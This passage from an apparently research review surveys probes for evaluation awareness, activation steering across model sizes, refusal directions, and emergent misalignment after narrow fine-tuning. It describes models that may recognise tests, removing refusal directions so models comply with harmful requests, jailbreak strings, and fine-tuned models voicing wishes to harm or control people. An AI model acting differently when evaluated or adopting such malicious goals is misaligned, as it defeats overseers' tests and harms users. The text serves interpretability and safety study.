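The depth at which a probe works best also depends on which tokens it reads. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, probed six models with 7 to 49 billion parameters at the last token of the prompt. In five of them, the probe worked best in the middle layers or later. In the largest, Nemotron-49B, the signal was clear in the earliest layers and then dropped to about chance. When they averaged over tokens instead, the probe could also separate the prompts in Nemotron's middle layers.

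Some early peaks may have little to do with recognising a test. By Manek's definition, a depth of 0.021 in the 48-layer Qwen 2.5 14B is the first layer, where the probe reads the residual stream before attention has moved any information between tokens. Averaged over a prompt, those activations reflect only which tokens it contains. A peak at this layer is therefore more likely to come from how often each word appears than from the explanation Manek suggests, which is that larger models might represent the test context more abstractly and so make it available earlier.

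### Tests, or prompts that look like tests

SAD's test prompts are synthetic multiple-choice questions, while its ordinary prompts are real user requests, so the two differ in vocabulary. Noël trained a classifier on word counts alone, and it separated them with an AUROC of 0.993. Words like "choice" indicated a test prompt, and words like "write" indicated a user request.

Even a meaningless direction can therefore score well. In each of Manek's pairs, Noël randomly chose which answer counted as "test". This removed the direction's meaning but left the rest of the method unchanged. On four Qwen 2.5 models, the resulting directions reached 70–116% of the published scores. Nguyen and colleagues' random directions did much worse, but the team tested them only at the layer where the real probe did best, without choosing a new layer for each direction.

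Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, tested whether a probe on Llama 3.1 8B responds to a prompt's purpose or its format. The probe, a logistic regression trained on benchmark questions and ordinary chat, labelled 94.5% of user requests as tests after a language model rewrote them in benchmark format. It labelled none of the conversational prompts from a dialogue benchmark as tests. Rewriting user requests in an academic tone made almost no difference, so the probe was responding to the template rather than the style.

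When Devbunova trained the probe on all four kinds of prompt, its error on rewritten requests fell to 7.2%, and it correctly classified every conversational test prompt. This shows that a linear probe can learn the labels when the prompt's format doesn't reveal them. It is weaker evidence of test awareness in the model, because the training and test prompts came from the same four sources. The conversational test prompts are just opening lines of dialogues, and a probe could learn to identify their source.

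In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result for probes. When they rewrote SAD prompts, models became much worse at saying which ones were tests. Gemma 2 9B's accuracy, for example, fell from 0.575 to 0.338. A probe trained on the original prompts still had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on the rewritten ones. However, the rewrites were meant to preserve meaning, so a probe that only recognised the subject matter would also score well.

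### What is readable at every size

Heidari and colleagues' design avoids some of these problems. They built their direction from 16 pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair describe the same task, but one tells the model it is talking to a real user and the other an AI evaluator. They tested the direction on prompts from an honesty benchmark and real user requests. All six models had a layer with an AUROC above 0.7, and random directions didn't explain the result. However, the benchmark prompts and user requests still differ in topic, style and length.

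The signal was already present in two Olmo 3 models before any post-training, and it became stronger after fine-tuning on example conversations. It didn't predict whether the models' replies would show evaluation awareness. On prompts from the honesty benchmark, an AI judge found no sign of it in at least 93.9% of each model's replies, and the probe's scores were about as weakly related to the judge's ratings as scores from a random direction were.

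Nayan and colleagues compared probes with behaviour in more models. They asked 37 open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters whether conversations came from tests. AUROC rose by only about 0.07 for each tenfold increase in size, while instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, added 0.05 to 0.17 within a family. The best score fell from 0.714 to 0.622 on Devbunova's prompts, so part of this ability was sensitivity to format. Across models, the strength of the probe signal was uncorrelated with the ability to identify tests when asked. The probe signal was again strongest in Llama 3.2 1B, with an AUROC of 0.860, close to Manek's 0.873, but that model did little better than chance when Manek asked it directly.

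Some layer separates prompts that look like tests from prompts that look like ordinary use, both in models with fewer than a billion parameters and in one with 70 billion. The best layer and the growth curve don't carry over from the smaller models to the larger one. A company that finds this signal in a small model should expect to find something similar in its frontier model, but it would have to search the layers again, and it couldn't tell from the score alone whether the larger model was more aware of tests.

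Noël estimates that a fair comparison between models needs about nine or ten wordings, while current studies use one. More test prompts of the same kind would help little, because the main source of error is that the ranking of the models changes with the wording. Noël also recommends reporting the score of a meaningless direction beside each result.

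## Steering across model sizes

A developer who finds a direction for evaluation awareness may want to subtract it during safety tests, so that the model behaves as it would in ordinary use. This requires steering to work in models as large as the developer's. Some experiments suggest that larger models are harder to steer, and others suggest the opposite. The experiments also differ in steering strength, the layers steered, and the criteria for success.

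### Strength, layer and starting point

Most current language models rescale the residual stream to a standard length before each layer reads it, so the effect of adding $\alpha v$ to an activation $h$ depends mainly on the relative size of the push:

$$r = \frac{\lVert \alpha v \rVert}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

Suppose a typical activation has length 50 in a small model and 200 in a large one. A steering vector of length 10 is then 20% as long as the activation in the small model and 5% as long in the large one. A researcher who used the same vector length in both would find the large model harder to steer, even if the two were equally sensitive to vectors of the same relative length.

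Another problem is that large steering vectors can change a model's behaviour whatever their direction. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) used vectors much larger than the changes that occur naturally in its two models, and compared them with vectors of the same length in other directions. In a Llama model, the intended vector had an effect of 0.82 and the others at most 0.09. In a Qwen model, the intended vector had an effect of 0.54, while three non-random comparison vectors had effects of 0.61 to 0.67.

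The choice of layers matters too. Some researchers steer at one layer and others at every layer. Steering at every layer means 16 interventions in a 1-billion-parameter Llama and 80 in a 70-billion-parameter one.

A model's starting probabilities can also hide the effect of steering. Adding 1 to the log-odds of an answer raises its probability from 50% to 73%, but from 95% to only 98%. A large model that already refuses nearly every harmful request will therefore seem hard to steer towards refusal. Tan and colleagues' 2024 study of steering reliability reduced this problem by using logits, the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes their steerability score, which uses the difference between the logits of two answers at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. The same work counts the prompts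 on which steering backfires, since an average can hide them. If steering adds 2 to the difference on 70% of prompts and subtracts 1 on the rest, the average still rises by 1.1.

Steering works only within a limited range of strengths, above which the text becomes incoherent and below which nothing changes. When Billa subtracted a refusal direction from a 1-billion-parameter Llama, the model began to comply with harmful requests. At four times that strength, it got stuck repeating itself. If this range narrows as models grow, the best achievable effect shrinks, even if weak steering works as well as it does in small models.

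### A fall from 7 to 13 billion parameters

The best-known evidence that steering weakens comes from Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*. They gave the chat versions of LLaMA-2 multiple-choice questions in which one answer refuses a dangerous request. At each layer they built a vector from the average difference between refusing and not refusing. They then added or subtracted it at one layer at a time and recorded how much the probability of the refusing answer changed. For the peak effect $y$ in a model with $x$ billion parameters, they fitted

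$$y = 0.081 + 2.4\,e^{-0.42x}$$

This gives about 0.21 for the 7-billion-parameter model, 0.09 for the 13-billion one and 0.08 for the 70-billion one. About 92% of the drop occurs between the two smaller models, and a further fivefold increase in size makes almost no difference.

Ali and colleagues fitted an exponential curve with three adjustable numbers to results from only three models. Such a curve can pass exactly through any three values that fall at a slowing rate, so the fit is no evidence that the decline is exponential. The curve also gives a change in probability of 1.66 for a model with 1 billion parameters, which is impossible because a probability can't change by more than 1.

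Ali and colleagues suspect that larger models "drown out" the vector because they do more computation after it is added. Their own results don't fit this explanation well. Steering worked best about 40% of the way through the layers, which leaves roughly 19, 24 and 48 later layers in the three models. Most of the drop came with the first five extra layers, and the next 24 made almost no difference.

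Ali and colleagues also scaled each vector to the typical length of the difference between activations when refusing and when not refusing, rather than to the length of the activations themselves. The relative push $r$ may therefore have varied between the models. In all three, steering away from refusal worked better than steering towards it, which they attribute to post-training that had already pushed refusal close to its maximum. If so, their results partly reflect how much room was left for change. The recipe matters too, as Marks and Tegmark's opposite trends within the same model family show.

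### Incoherent before wrong

*Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, a 2026 forum post, describes a test of whether steering can make a model accept something false. Its author had Claude run the test on Google's Gemma 3 models. The question was what type of bird a caracara is (it's a falcon). The steering vector was the activation at "owl" minus the activation at "hawk" in a sentence about the caracara. At each steering strength, the test recorded how often the answer contained the word "owl" and how well the model did on five simple Python problems.

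The smaller models gave the wrong answer but could still program over a range of steering strengths. The larger ones became incoherent before they said "owl". Only the three smaller models were tested on two further questions, about a capital city and a planet, and the usable range again narrowed with size.

The author thinks that making a model state a specific false fact is probably harder than other kinds of steering, and says poor technique may also have contributed. A vague inference such as "this may be a test" might be easier to override. These points explain why steering was hard overall, but not why it got harder with size, which is the author's worry. One commenter objected that the experiment used the simplest form of steering, and that better vectors might still work on larger models. Another recommended steering at more layers and using more varied questions, and reported no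 clear limit with a different method on Gemma 3 models up to 12 billion parameters.

Another weakness of the owl vector is that it contrasts two wrong answers, so it doesn't push specifically against "falcon". The larger models may also have given the right answer a higher probability to begin with. Lowering that probability from 90% to 50% takes a change of 2.2 in log-odds, while lowering it from 99.9% to 50% takes 6.9. The author similarly suggests that larger models recall facts through more layers and with more redundancy. If so, the result is about well-known facts and may not apply to steering a model's tone or its willingness to refuse.

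### Models that correct themselves

Steering sometimes works at first, but then the model recovers. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday and technical subjects while boosting an unrelated SAE feature at every token. In one example, they asked Llama 3.3 70B how to calculate probabilities while boosting a feature for body positions. The model began to explain probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying. Then it wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a much better explanation, though with a stray reference to a law of optics.

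Under steering, Llama 3.3 70B corrected itself and improved in 3.8% of responses, compared with less than 1% for Llama 3.1 8B and for Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Instructing the 70B model to get back on track if it went off topic raised its rate to 14.8%. Without steering, the models never restarted an answer in 7,892 responses.

To look for a cause, McKenzie and colleagues found 26 SAE features that respond differently to on-topic and off-topic answers. Setting these to zero lowered the rate from 3.8% to 2.8%. Zeroing random features that are active about as often and as strongly didn't lower it. The 26 features are a mixed group, though, and the researchers don't claim to have found a dedicated monitoring circuit.

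The model may not need to detect the steering to correct itself. McKenzie and colleagues copied the off-topic beginnings of steered responses into an unsteered run of the same model. The unsteered model restarted its answer in 7–13.5% of cases, compared with 2–3% for the steered model. About 95% of its corrections succeeded, compared with about half of the steered model's. Off-topic text alone can therefore trigger a correction, and continued steering makes recovery harder.

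The relevance of the text after the restart is harder to explain. With steering still on, continuations scored 8.7 for relevance when they started from scratch and 30.4 when they followed a clean on-topic passage. Text after a real self-correction scored 54.5. The wording of the correction might help more than ordinary on-topic text, or the restart might engage some other mechanism.

McKenzie and colleagues say they can't separate the effect of size from the effects of architecture and training. Only one of their models has more than 27 billion parameters, and they steered it at 41% of its depth, compared with 48–62% for the others. In one respect, the difference seems to be more than a habit of writing "wait". When they fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama on examples of self-correction, it restarted more often, but the share of restarts that improved the answer didn't rise.

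They describe their result as consistent with the decline Ali and colleagues found, but self-correction can't have caused that decline, because a model that picks one of two answers has no chance to start again. Their experiment also can't show whether the 70B model needed stronger steering, because they set the strength of each feature so that first attempts scored about 30 out of 100, which removed any such difference before the comparison. More than 96% of the 70B model's steered responses didn't recover through self-correction.

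### Predicting what can be steered

Billa's results point the other way, at least among small models. The experiments used the Pythia models and 23 concepts with two possible one-word answers, such as Europe or Asia. The effect is the largest rise in the probability of the target word at any layer, averaged over concepts:

| | 160M | 410M | 1B | 2.8B | 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average effect | 0.011 | 0.038 | 0.022 | 0.030 | 0.037 |
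| Concepts predicted to be steerable | 5 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 9 |

The average steering effect jumps once and then shows no clear trend as models get larger. Billa describes it as growing about 3.4 times from the smallest model to the largest, but the 410-million-parameter model already matches the 6.9-billion-parameter one. The number of steerable concepts rises more steadily and levels off at 2.8 billion parameters.

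The second row comes from a diagnostic that requires no steering. In its last step, a model multiplies the final activation by an output matrix $W_U$ to score every word in its vocabulary. The *logit lens* applies the same matrix to an earlier layer's activation, as if the model had to answer at that point. For each layer, Billa measures the share of prompts on which the correct word already scores highest. A concept counts as steerable if this share exceeds 10% at some layer.

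The reason it should predict steering is that, if we ignore the rescaling,

$$W_U(h + \alpha v) = W_U h + \alpha W_U v$$

so the push favours whichever words score highest in $W_U v$. If the output matrix can already read the answers at a layer, the difference between the activations for two answers probably points at the right words. A trained probe can find some other separating direction that the output matrix ignores, which would explain why Billa's probes succeeded at layers where steering did nothing.

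Across five models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, the diagnostic's peak value had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the strongest steering effect. Values from the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen also predicted which concepts would steer well in Llama 3.1 8B, with a correlation of 0.85. Researchers could therefore test many concepts on a small model and then try only the promising ones on a larger one.

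Part of that correlation arises because steering almost always has an effect near zero on concepts whose answers never become readable. When Billa kept only concepts above the 10% threshold and predicted within a single model, the correlation was still 0.84 in Llama 3.1 8B but fell to 0.50 in Pythia 2.8B. The cross-model figure is not corrected in this way. The diagnostic also predicts only a ranking, not effect sizes. Steering towards a continent raised the target's probability by 0.20 in Gemma-2-2B and by 0.77 in Llama 3.1 8B. Billa tested one-word answers, whereas deception or evaluation awareness would show up over many words.

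### Stronger effects with tuned strength

In *Aggregate and conquer* (2025), Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues steer every layer at once, choosing the strength for each concept and model. Their steering vectors come from a nonlinear classifier that identifies the directions its predictions depend on most. A later version appeared in *Science* in 2026. According to UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements*, the team "observed that newer and larger LLMs were more steerable". This observation doesn't separate the effect of size from that of release date, and the team didn't test closed models.

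Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, give numbers for three Llama 3 models on 11 tasks, including positive sentiment, step-by-step maths and refusing toxic requests. They compare a fixed strength with one that depends on the activation:

$$h + (c \cdot h + c_0)\, v$$

Here $c$ and $c_0$ are learned separately for each layer from about ten example answers per task. The steering can therefore be strong at one token and weak or even reversed at the next. The table shows average scores out of 100:

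| Steering | 1B | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed strength, difference of means | 46.8 | 75.9 | 74.6 |
| Fixed strength, random direction | 22.9 | 24.7 | 35.6 |
| Varying strength, difference of means | 58.6 | 77.5 | 87.2 |
| Varying strength, random direction | 46.5 | 63.1 | 65.6 |

At a fixed strength, steering improves with model size up to 8 billion parameters, then plateaus. When the strength varies, steering with the same directions scores almost 10 points higher in the 70B model than in the 8B model. So the plateau at fixed strength doesn't show that the directions have stopped working in the larger model.

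But these scores measure task performance, and a larger model is better at maths and translation to begin with. Subtracting the scores for random directions roughly corrects for this. The real direction's advantage then goes from 24 to 51 to 39 points with fixed strength, and from 12 to 14 to 22 points with varying strength. Random directions also score high with varying strength, which shows that the learned strengths contribute a lot by themselves.

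Tuning matters more for some behaviours than for others. With vectors from the nonlinear classifier, varying the strength raised the average score across the three Llamas and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen from 42 to 76 for step-by-step maths, but only from 86 to 87.5 for positive sentiment.

### Steering compared with asking

Developers can often get the behaviour they want by asking for it, so steering should also be compared with prompting. *AxBench* (2025) tests both on hundreds of concepts that the model should work into its answers, and the score also depends on whether the answer follows the user's instruction. Difference-of-means steering did about equally well in the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models, while prompting did better in the larger model, which widened its lead over steering. Increasing the steering strength didn't close the gap, because it made the models worse at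 following instructions.

*Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) shows that better training makes steering more effective. The steering vectors were trained on pairs of answers, one with a concept and one without, to make the first more likely when the vector is added and the second more likely when its direction is removed. On Gemma models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, this substantially narrowed the gap between steering and prompting. For suppressing a concept, the method matched standard training on the two Gemma 2 models and beat it on the larger Gemma 3 models. It also withstood jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's instructions) that defeated suppression by prompting.

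These results don't isolate the effect of model size, because the two larger models belong to a newer generation and Wu and colleagues tested them on 100 concepts instead of 500. Turner and colleagues had found in 2025 that a related training method was less effective on models of the size that companies deploy. Wu and colleagues suspect this was because the method held the steered model too close to its original behaviour. If they are right, the weaker results came from the training objective rather than from a limit of large models.

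### Reliability from one model to the next

Differences between models of similar size can be larger than any trend with size. Tan and colleagues found that steering couldn't reliably change some concepts, and *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) summarises their results as varying substantially with architecture and layer.

*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) is the widest test, covering three methods on up to 36 models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. One method, function vectors, averages the outputs of selected attention heads on prompts with worked examples, such as countries and their capitals. Adding the result to the model's activations on a prompt without examples should make the model do the same task. With the original settings, only 20% of combinations of model and task reached 90% of the accuracy that five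 worked examples give. A search over layers, strengths and numbers of heads raised that share to 52%.

Task vectors, a simpler variant, replace one layer's activation with one taken from a prompt that contains examples. They reached the 90% mark in 35% of combinations, but were more consistent in larger models and worked reasonably well in all seven models with at least 13 billion parameters.

The third method, DoLa, raises the probability of words that become more likely between an earlier layer and the last one. On one TruthfulQA measure, it raised the score of the original 7-billion-parameter Llama from 0.41 to 0.52. It left Llama 3's score unchanged at 8 and 70 billion parameters and lowered Qwen 2 72B's from 0.63 to 0.46. The paper that introduced DoLa tested only the original Llama family. Da Silva and colleagues compared the models' depth, width, vocabulary and attention design and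 found no clear architectural cause for these differences.

Post-training can change how well steering works even when size and architecture are the same. In *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, Liu and Sreedhar studied questions that tempt people into known errors, such as ignoring how common something is. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering along a probe direction moved the share of tempting wrong answers steadily between 31% and 69%. In a version of the model trained on the outputs of a reasoning model, the same procedure moved the share by only 5 percentage points, with no steady trend, although a probe could still detect the distinction it was trained on.

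The reasoning version may have needed stronger steering, since Liu and Sreedhar used the same scale for both versions. They claim only that this form of steering can fail in the reasoning version, and they don't rule out that calibrated strengths or steering at more layers would work. Still, most frontier models now reason at length before they answer, and results from a small chat model are a poor guide to how those models respond to steering.

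A steering vector can also lose much of its effect within a single model when the task changes. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) built 36 vectors from prompts that elicit a style or trait, then applied them to writing summaries and emails, where the styles and traits came through much less strongly than on the original prompts. A comparison across model sizes can miss this drop if it tests vectors only on the prompts used to build them.

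### How far the results fit together

The studies disagree partly because they cover different model sizes. Billa's sweep ends at 6.9 billion parameters and Ali and colleagues' begins at 7 billion, so a rise in the first and a fall in the second don't conflict. Hsu and colleagues' fixed-strength results, which cover both ranges, rise and then level off. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reviews other work that likewise found that effectiveness doesn't change linearly with size, and that larger models aren't necessarily easier to steer.

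The steering method probably explains more of the difference in results than model size does. Ali and colleagues steered one layer, with a strength set by a formula, and found the clearest decline in steering's effect as models grew. Large models mostly responded well when researchers tuned the strength for each model. Vitenko's direction for checking less, carried over from a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 to the 235-billion-parameter one, shortened the larger model's output by about as much as the smaller one's. Settings copied from a small model may fail in a large one even if the large model can be steered.

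None of these sweeps holds the relative push $r$ constant, so they don't test the prediction that self-repair weakens a push of a given relative size in deeper models. To test it, researchers would need to plot the effect in log-odds against $r$ at every model size, and record whether the text is still coherent at each strength. The caracara experiment comes closest to plotting the whole window, but it used one contrast per question and only five programming problems. It also most resembles steering a model to believe it isn't being evaluated, so a developer who relies on that kind of steering should measure the window in the model being tested.

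## Refusal and misalignment directions, from small models to large

Much of the work on steering concerns refusal, and researchers have retested one early result about it on several generations of models. They have also retested *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model malicious on unrelated subjects. Both findings changed as researchers tested larger and newer kinds of models and used better methods.

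### One refusal direction in 13 models

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed candidate directions from the difference between its mean activations on harmful and harmless instructions, and kept the one that worked best. When they removed this direction from the activations, the models refused far fewer harmful requests. When they added it, the models refused harmless requests. For example, when asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B answered that yoga could be dangerous.

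A direction with the same function therefore exists in models that differ 40-fold in size, which meets Trott's minimum requirement for calling it the same finding. There is much less evidence about mechanism. Arditi and colleagues traced the components that write the direction only in the 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen, not in the larger models. Eight attention heads contributed most, and a string of text that defeats refusals drew those heads' attention away from the harmful instruction.

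The size of the effect depends on the family and on the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. The table shows the percentage of 159 harmful requests that models complied with once the direction was gone:

| Model | With default system prompt | Without |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 22.6 | 79.9 |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 6.9 | 61.0 |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 4.4 | 62.9 |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2 | 74.8 |
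| Qwen 14B | 84.3 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 72B | 78.0 | 79.2 |

With the system prompt, larger LLaMA-2 models seem much more resistant. Most of the increase comes between 7 and 13 billion parameters, where Ali and colleagues also saw refusal steering weaken. Without the system prompt, the 70-billion-parameter model is no more resistant than the 13-billion one, and Qwen shows no clear trend in either column. A study of LLaMA-2 alone, with default settings, would have suggested that the finding holds less well in larger models.

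Removing the direction had little effect on most tests of general ability, but TruthfulQA scores fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points in the largest model of each family. TruthfulQA's questions cover conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to the subjects models refuse to discuss. Arditi and colleagues warned that their findings might not extend to larger models, including the best proprietary ones. They also left open whether the direction represents refusal or something else, such as harm or danger.

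### From a line to a cone

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by optimisation instead of averaging. They looked for whole regions of activation space in which every direction controls refusal:

$$r = \lambda_1 b_1 + \dots + \lambda_n b_n, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

The vectors $b_i$ are at right angles to each other, and the set of all such $r$ is an $n$-dimensional cone. The weights can't be negative, because a negative weight could push against refusal. The tested Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models all had cones of up to five dimensions.

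This is compatible with the 2024 experiments, because any one direction inside the cone still works by itself, but it contradicts the idea that each model has only one such direction.

Wollschläger and colleagues also found that the geometry changed with size in Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. At every size, adding dimensions to the cone made its weakest directions less effective, but they weakened faster in the smaller models. They suggest this is because the larger models' activations have more dimensions, with 5,120 in the largest model and 1,536 in the smallest. If so, the larger cones may not mean that refusal is more complicated in larger models. An optimiser has more room in a wider model to find directions that control refusal, whether or not the model uses them when it refuses a request on its own.

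Directions at right angles can still affect each other. In Gemma 2 2B, removing one refusal direction changed how strongly the activations in later layers pointed along another, because the layers in between combine them. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore propose a stricter test, under which two directions are *representationally independent* if removing either one leaves the cosine between the activations and the other unchanged at every layer. They found several refusal directions that approximately meet this test, and removing more of them weakened refusal further. This is better evidence for several mechanisms than the cone is, although the team optimised all the directions towards the same target answers.

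The optimised directions also had smaller side effects. Across seven models, removing the difference-of-means direction lowered TruthfulQA scores by 3.0 to 8.3 points. The optimised directions reduced that loss by 40% on average, so part of it came from the method used to find the direction. In the four Qwen 2.5 models, the loss from removing the difference-of-means direction didn't shrink with size. From the smallest model to the largest, it was 3.6, 3.0, 4.4 and 7.5 points.

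### Different reasons to refuse

Models also decline requests that are too vague, or that require a body or tools they don't have. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, built a direction for each of 11 such categories in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, though some pairs were nearly perpendicular. The cosine between random directions in that model would typically be about 0.02, so the directions clearly have something in common, but they aren't the same.

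Steering along any of the 11 directions nevertheless had nearly the same effect. As the strength increased, the models refused more requests, both harmful and harmless, at a similar rate for every direction. The directions differed mainly in the style of refusal, such as citing a policy or asking for missing details. By contrast, removing the safety direction nearly eliminated refusals of harmful requests, but the models still declined roughly 30–50% of requests in the categories unrelated to safety.

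Adding a direction tests whether it is sufficient to cause refusal, and removing it tests whether it is necessary. Researchers who only added vectors would conclude that there is one refusal direction. Joad and colleagues found that many kinds of refusal share a core of SAE features, while other features are specific to certain styles or subjects, which helps explain why the two tests give different results. Nobody has shown whether the shared core is larger or smaller in a 70-billion-parameter model.

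Difference of means also mixes harm with refusal, because the model refuses the harmful prompts and answers the harmless ones. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, Zhao and colleagues separated the two in 2025. They found a harmfulness direction at the tokens of the instruction and a refusal direction at the tokens after it. Some jailbreaks suppressed refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful. A probe for harm could therefore detect a harmful request even when the model fails to refuse it.

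Refusals of harmless requests may be even harder to capture with one direction. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reports that explaining 80% of the variance in activations takes more dimensions for these refusals than for refusals of harmful requests. Some of the extra dimensions could reflect a wider range of subjects, so the number of dimensions isn't a direct count of refusal mechanisms.

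Training can change the number of dimensions without any change in size. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, studied the 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 and measured *stable rank*:

$$\frac{\lVert M \rVert_F^2}{\sigma_1^2}$$

Here $M$ is a table of changes, such as changes in activations, and $\sigma_1$ is its largest singular value, the amount of change along the main direction. The stable rank is 1 if all the changes lie along one line, and 10 if they spread equally over ten directions. Labunets links the low rank of refusal to training examples that begin in the same few ways. Training on more varied openings can raise the rank and make refusal harder to remove. Developers of larger models probably use different refusal data, so a difference in rank between a small and a large model could come from the data alone.

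### Reasoning models and mixtures of experts

Whether an ordinary chat model will refuse has to be determined before it writes the first word of its reply. A reasoning model writes a chain of thought first, so its refusal could be determined at any point in that chain. To test whether the reasoning affects refusal, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, gave 1,946 prompts to four open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. They sampled five chains of thought for each prompt and five answers for each chain, then scored each answer's compliance from 0 to 1.

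In all four models, the answers varied substantially less once the chain of thought was fixed, so the reasoning influences the outcome. For example, if one chain always led to a refusal and another always led to full compliance, the standard deviation would be 0.5 over all the answers but 0 within each chain.

On prompts where the reasoning mattered most, an 8-billion-parameter Llama often settled the outcome in its first sentence, while GPT-OSS-20B did so gradually. The Llama had learned to reason by imitating a larger model's text, whereas OpenAI trained GPT-OSS-20B with reinforcement learning and taught it to reason about safety policies. Yamaguchi and colleagues suspect that imitation teaches a model to produce text that looks like deliberation but doesn't fully work as deliberation. They can't rule out that the difference in size explains the result.

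They also found a refusal direction in each model. Removing it still increased harmful compliance, but less reliably than in ordinary chat models and with larger side effects, typically lowering scores on harmless reasoning tests by 5–30% in relative terms. *Beyond a Single Direction* (Yang, Meier and colleagues, 2026), which studied the same distilled Llama, found that refusal depends jointly on the activations and the written reasoning. Steering had less effect when the original reasoning stayed in place, presumably because the model could still read it. A direction in the residual stream therefore describes only part of the state that produces a refusal in a model like this.

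Many of the largest recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only a few of their experts on each token. Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026), in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, found a linear refusal direction in three such models, including GPT-OSS-20B. Refusal was spread unevenly over the experts, and the experts used more often on harmful prompts did not reliably yield effective directions. The refusal direction therefore isn't limited to dense models, but none of the reasoning or mixture-of-experts models in these tests is as large as the largest open models.

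### Broad misalignment depends on the training data

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, and the model began to express a wish to harm or control people in answers unrelated to code. They also saw the effect in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Later that year, Edward Turner and colleagues reproduced it with bad medical, financial and sports advice in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters.

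The first experiment and the later ones used different data, so together they don't show that size doesn't matter. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) tested both kinds of data across GPT-4o and open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters. Each fine-tuned model completed 240 harmless-looking sentence openings, such as what someone would do after a betrayal, and an AI judge rated the completions. For code, they counted a model as emergently misaligned only if it scored significantly worse than a copy trained on secure code.

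| Training data | Open models affected | Correlation with size |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 2 of 12 in both runs, 3 more in one run | 0.67 |
| Reckless medical advice | 12 of 12 | 0.90 |

The two models that insecure code affected in both runs have 235 and 671 billion parameters. A researcher trying to reproduce the GPT-4o result on small models with the original data would mostly have found no effect, and could have wrongly dismissed the result. With medical data, they would have found the effect at every size.

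The medical result is less surprising than the code result, because reckless advice to patients is already close to the harms that the sentence openings test for. The trend with size may have other causes. Models that started out better aligned worsened more, even after Schreiber and Goldstein controlled for size. Training time mattered too. In five of the seven runs where insecure code caused misalignment, the model had learned at least 90% of the coding task before the misalignment appeared. If larger models learn the task sooner, they spend more of an equally long training run past that point.

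In an earlier study of models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, Dickson and colleagues found a weak, statistically insignificant trend in the opposite direction, with less misalignment in larger models. Nearly all the strong effects from insecure code occur in models with more than 32 billion parameters.

### A shared direction, within limits

In 2025, Soligo and colleagues studied versions of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that had become misaligned after fine-tuning on different kinds of bad advice. They computed difference-of-means directions from these models and found them very similar, with cosines mostly above 0.8. Adding such a direction could induce misalignment, and removing one could reduce it. They concluded that different training sets lead models to the same internal representation.

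Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, extended the comparison to other data in two 32-billion-parameter models:

| Model | Training sets compared | Mean cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 | Medical and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo 3.1 | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo 3.1 | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen 2.5 | Medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
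| Qwen 2.5 | Medical advice and the same advice written as code | 0.46 |

The similarity seems to be high only when the training sets have a similar format. Rewriting the same content as code lowers the cosine to 0.46 (last row). An Olmo model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction lowered the rate to 1.3%, but removing the direction from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.3%. A developer who removes a misalignment direction found in one fine-tuned model could therefore make another version of the same model more misaligned.

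The models could share a common component despite these low cosines, because a large change in format could hide it. Suppose every misaligned model has the same change of length 1, plus an unrelated change specific to its training set. If the specific change has length 0.5 for both medical and financial advice, the cosine between their directions is 0.80. If it has length 5 for code, the cosine between code and either kind of advice falls to 0.18. A hidden common component wouldn't by itself explain why removing the code direction more than tripled the misalignment rate.

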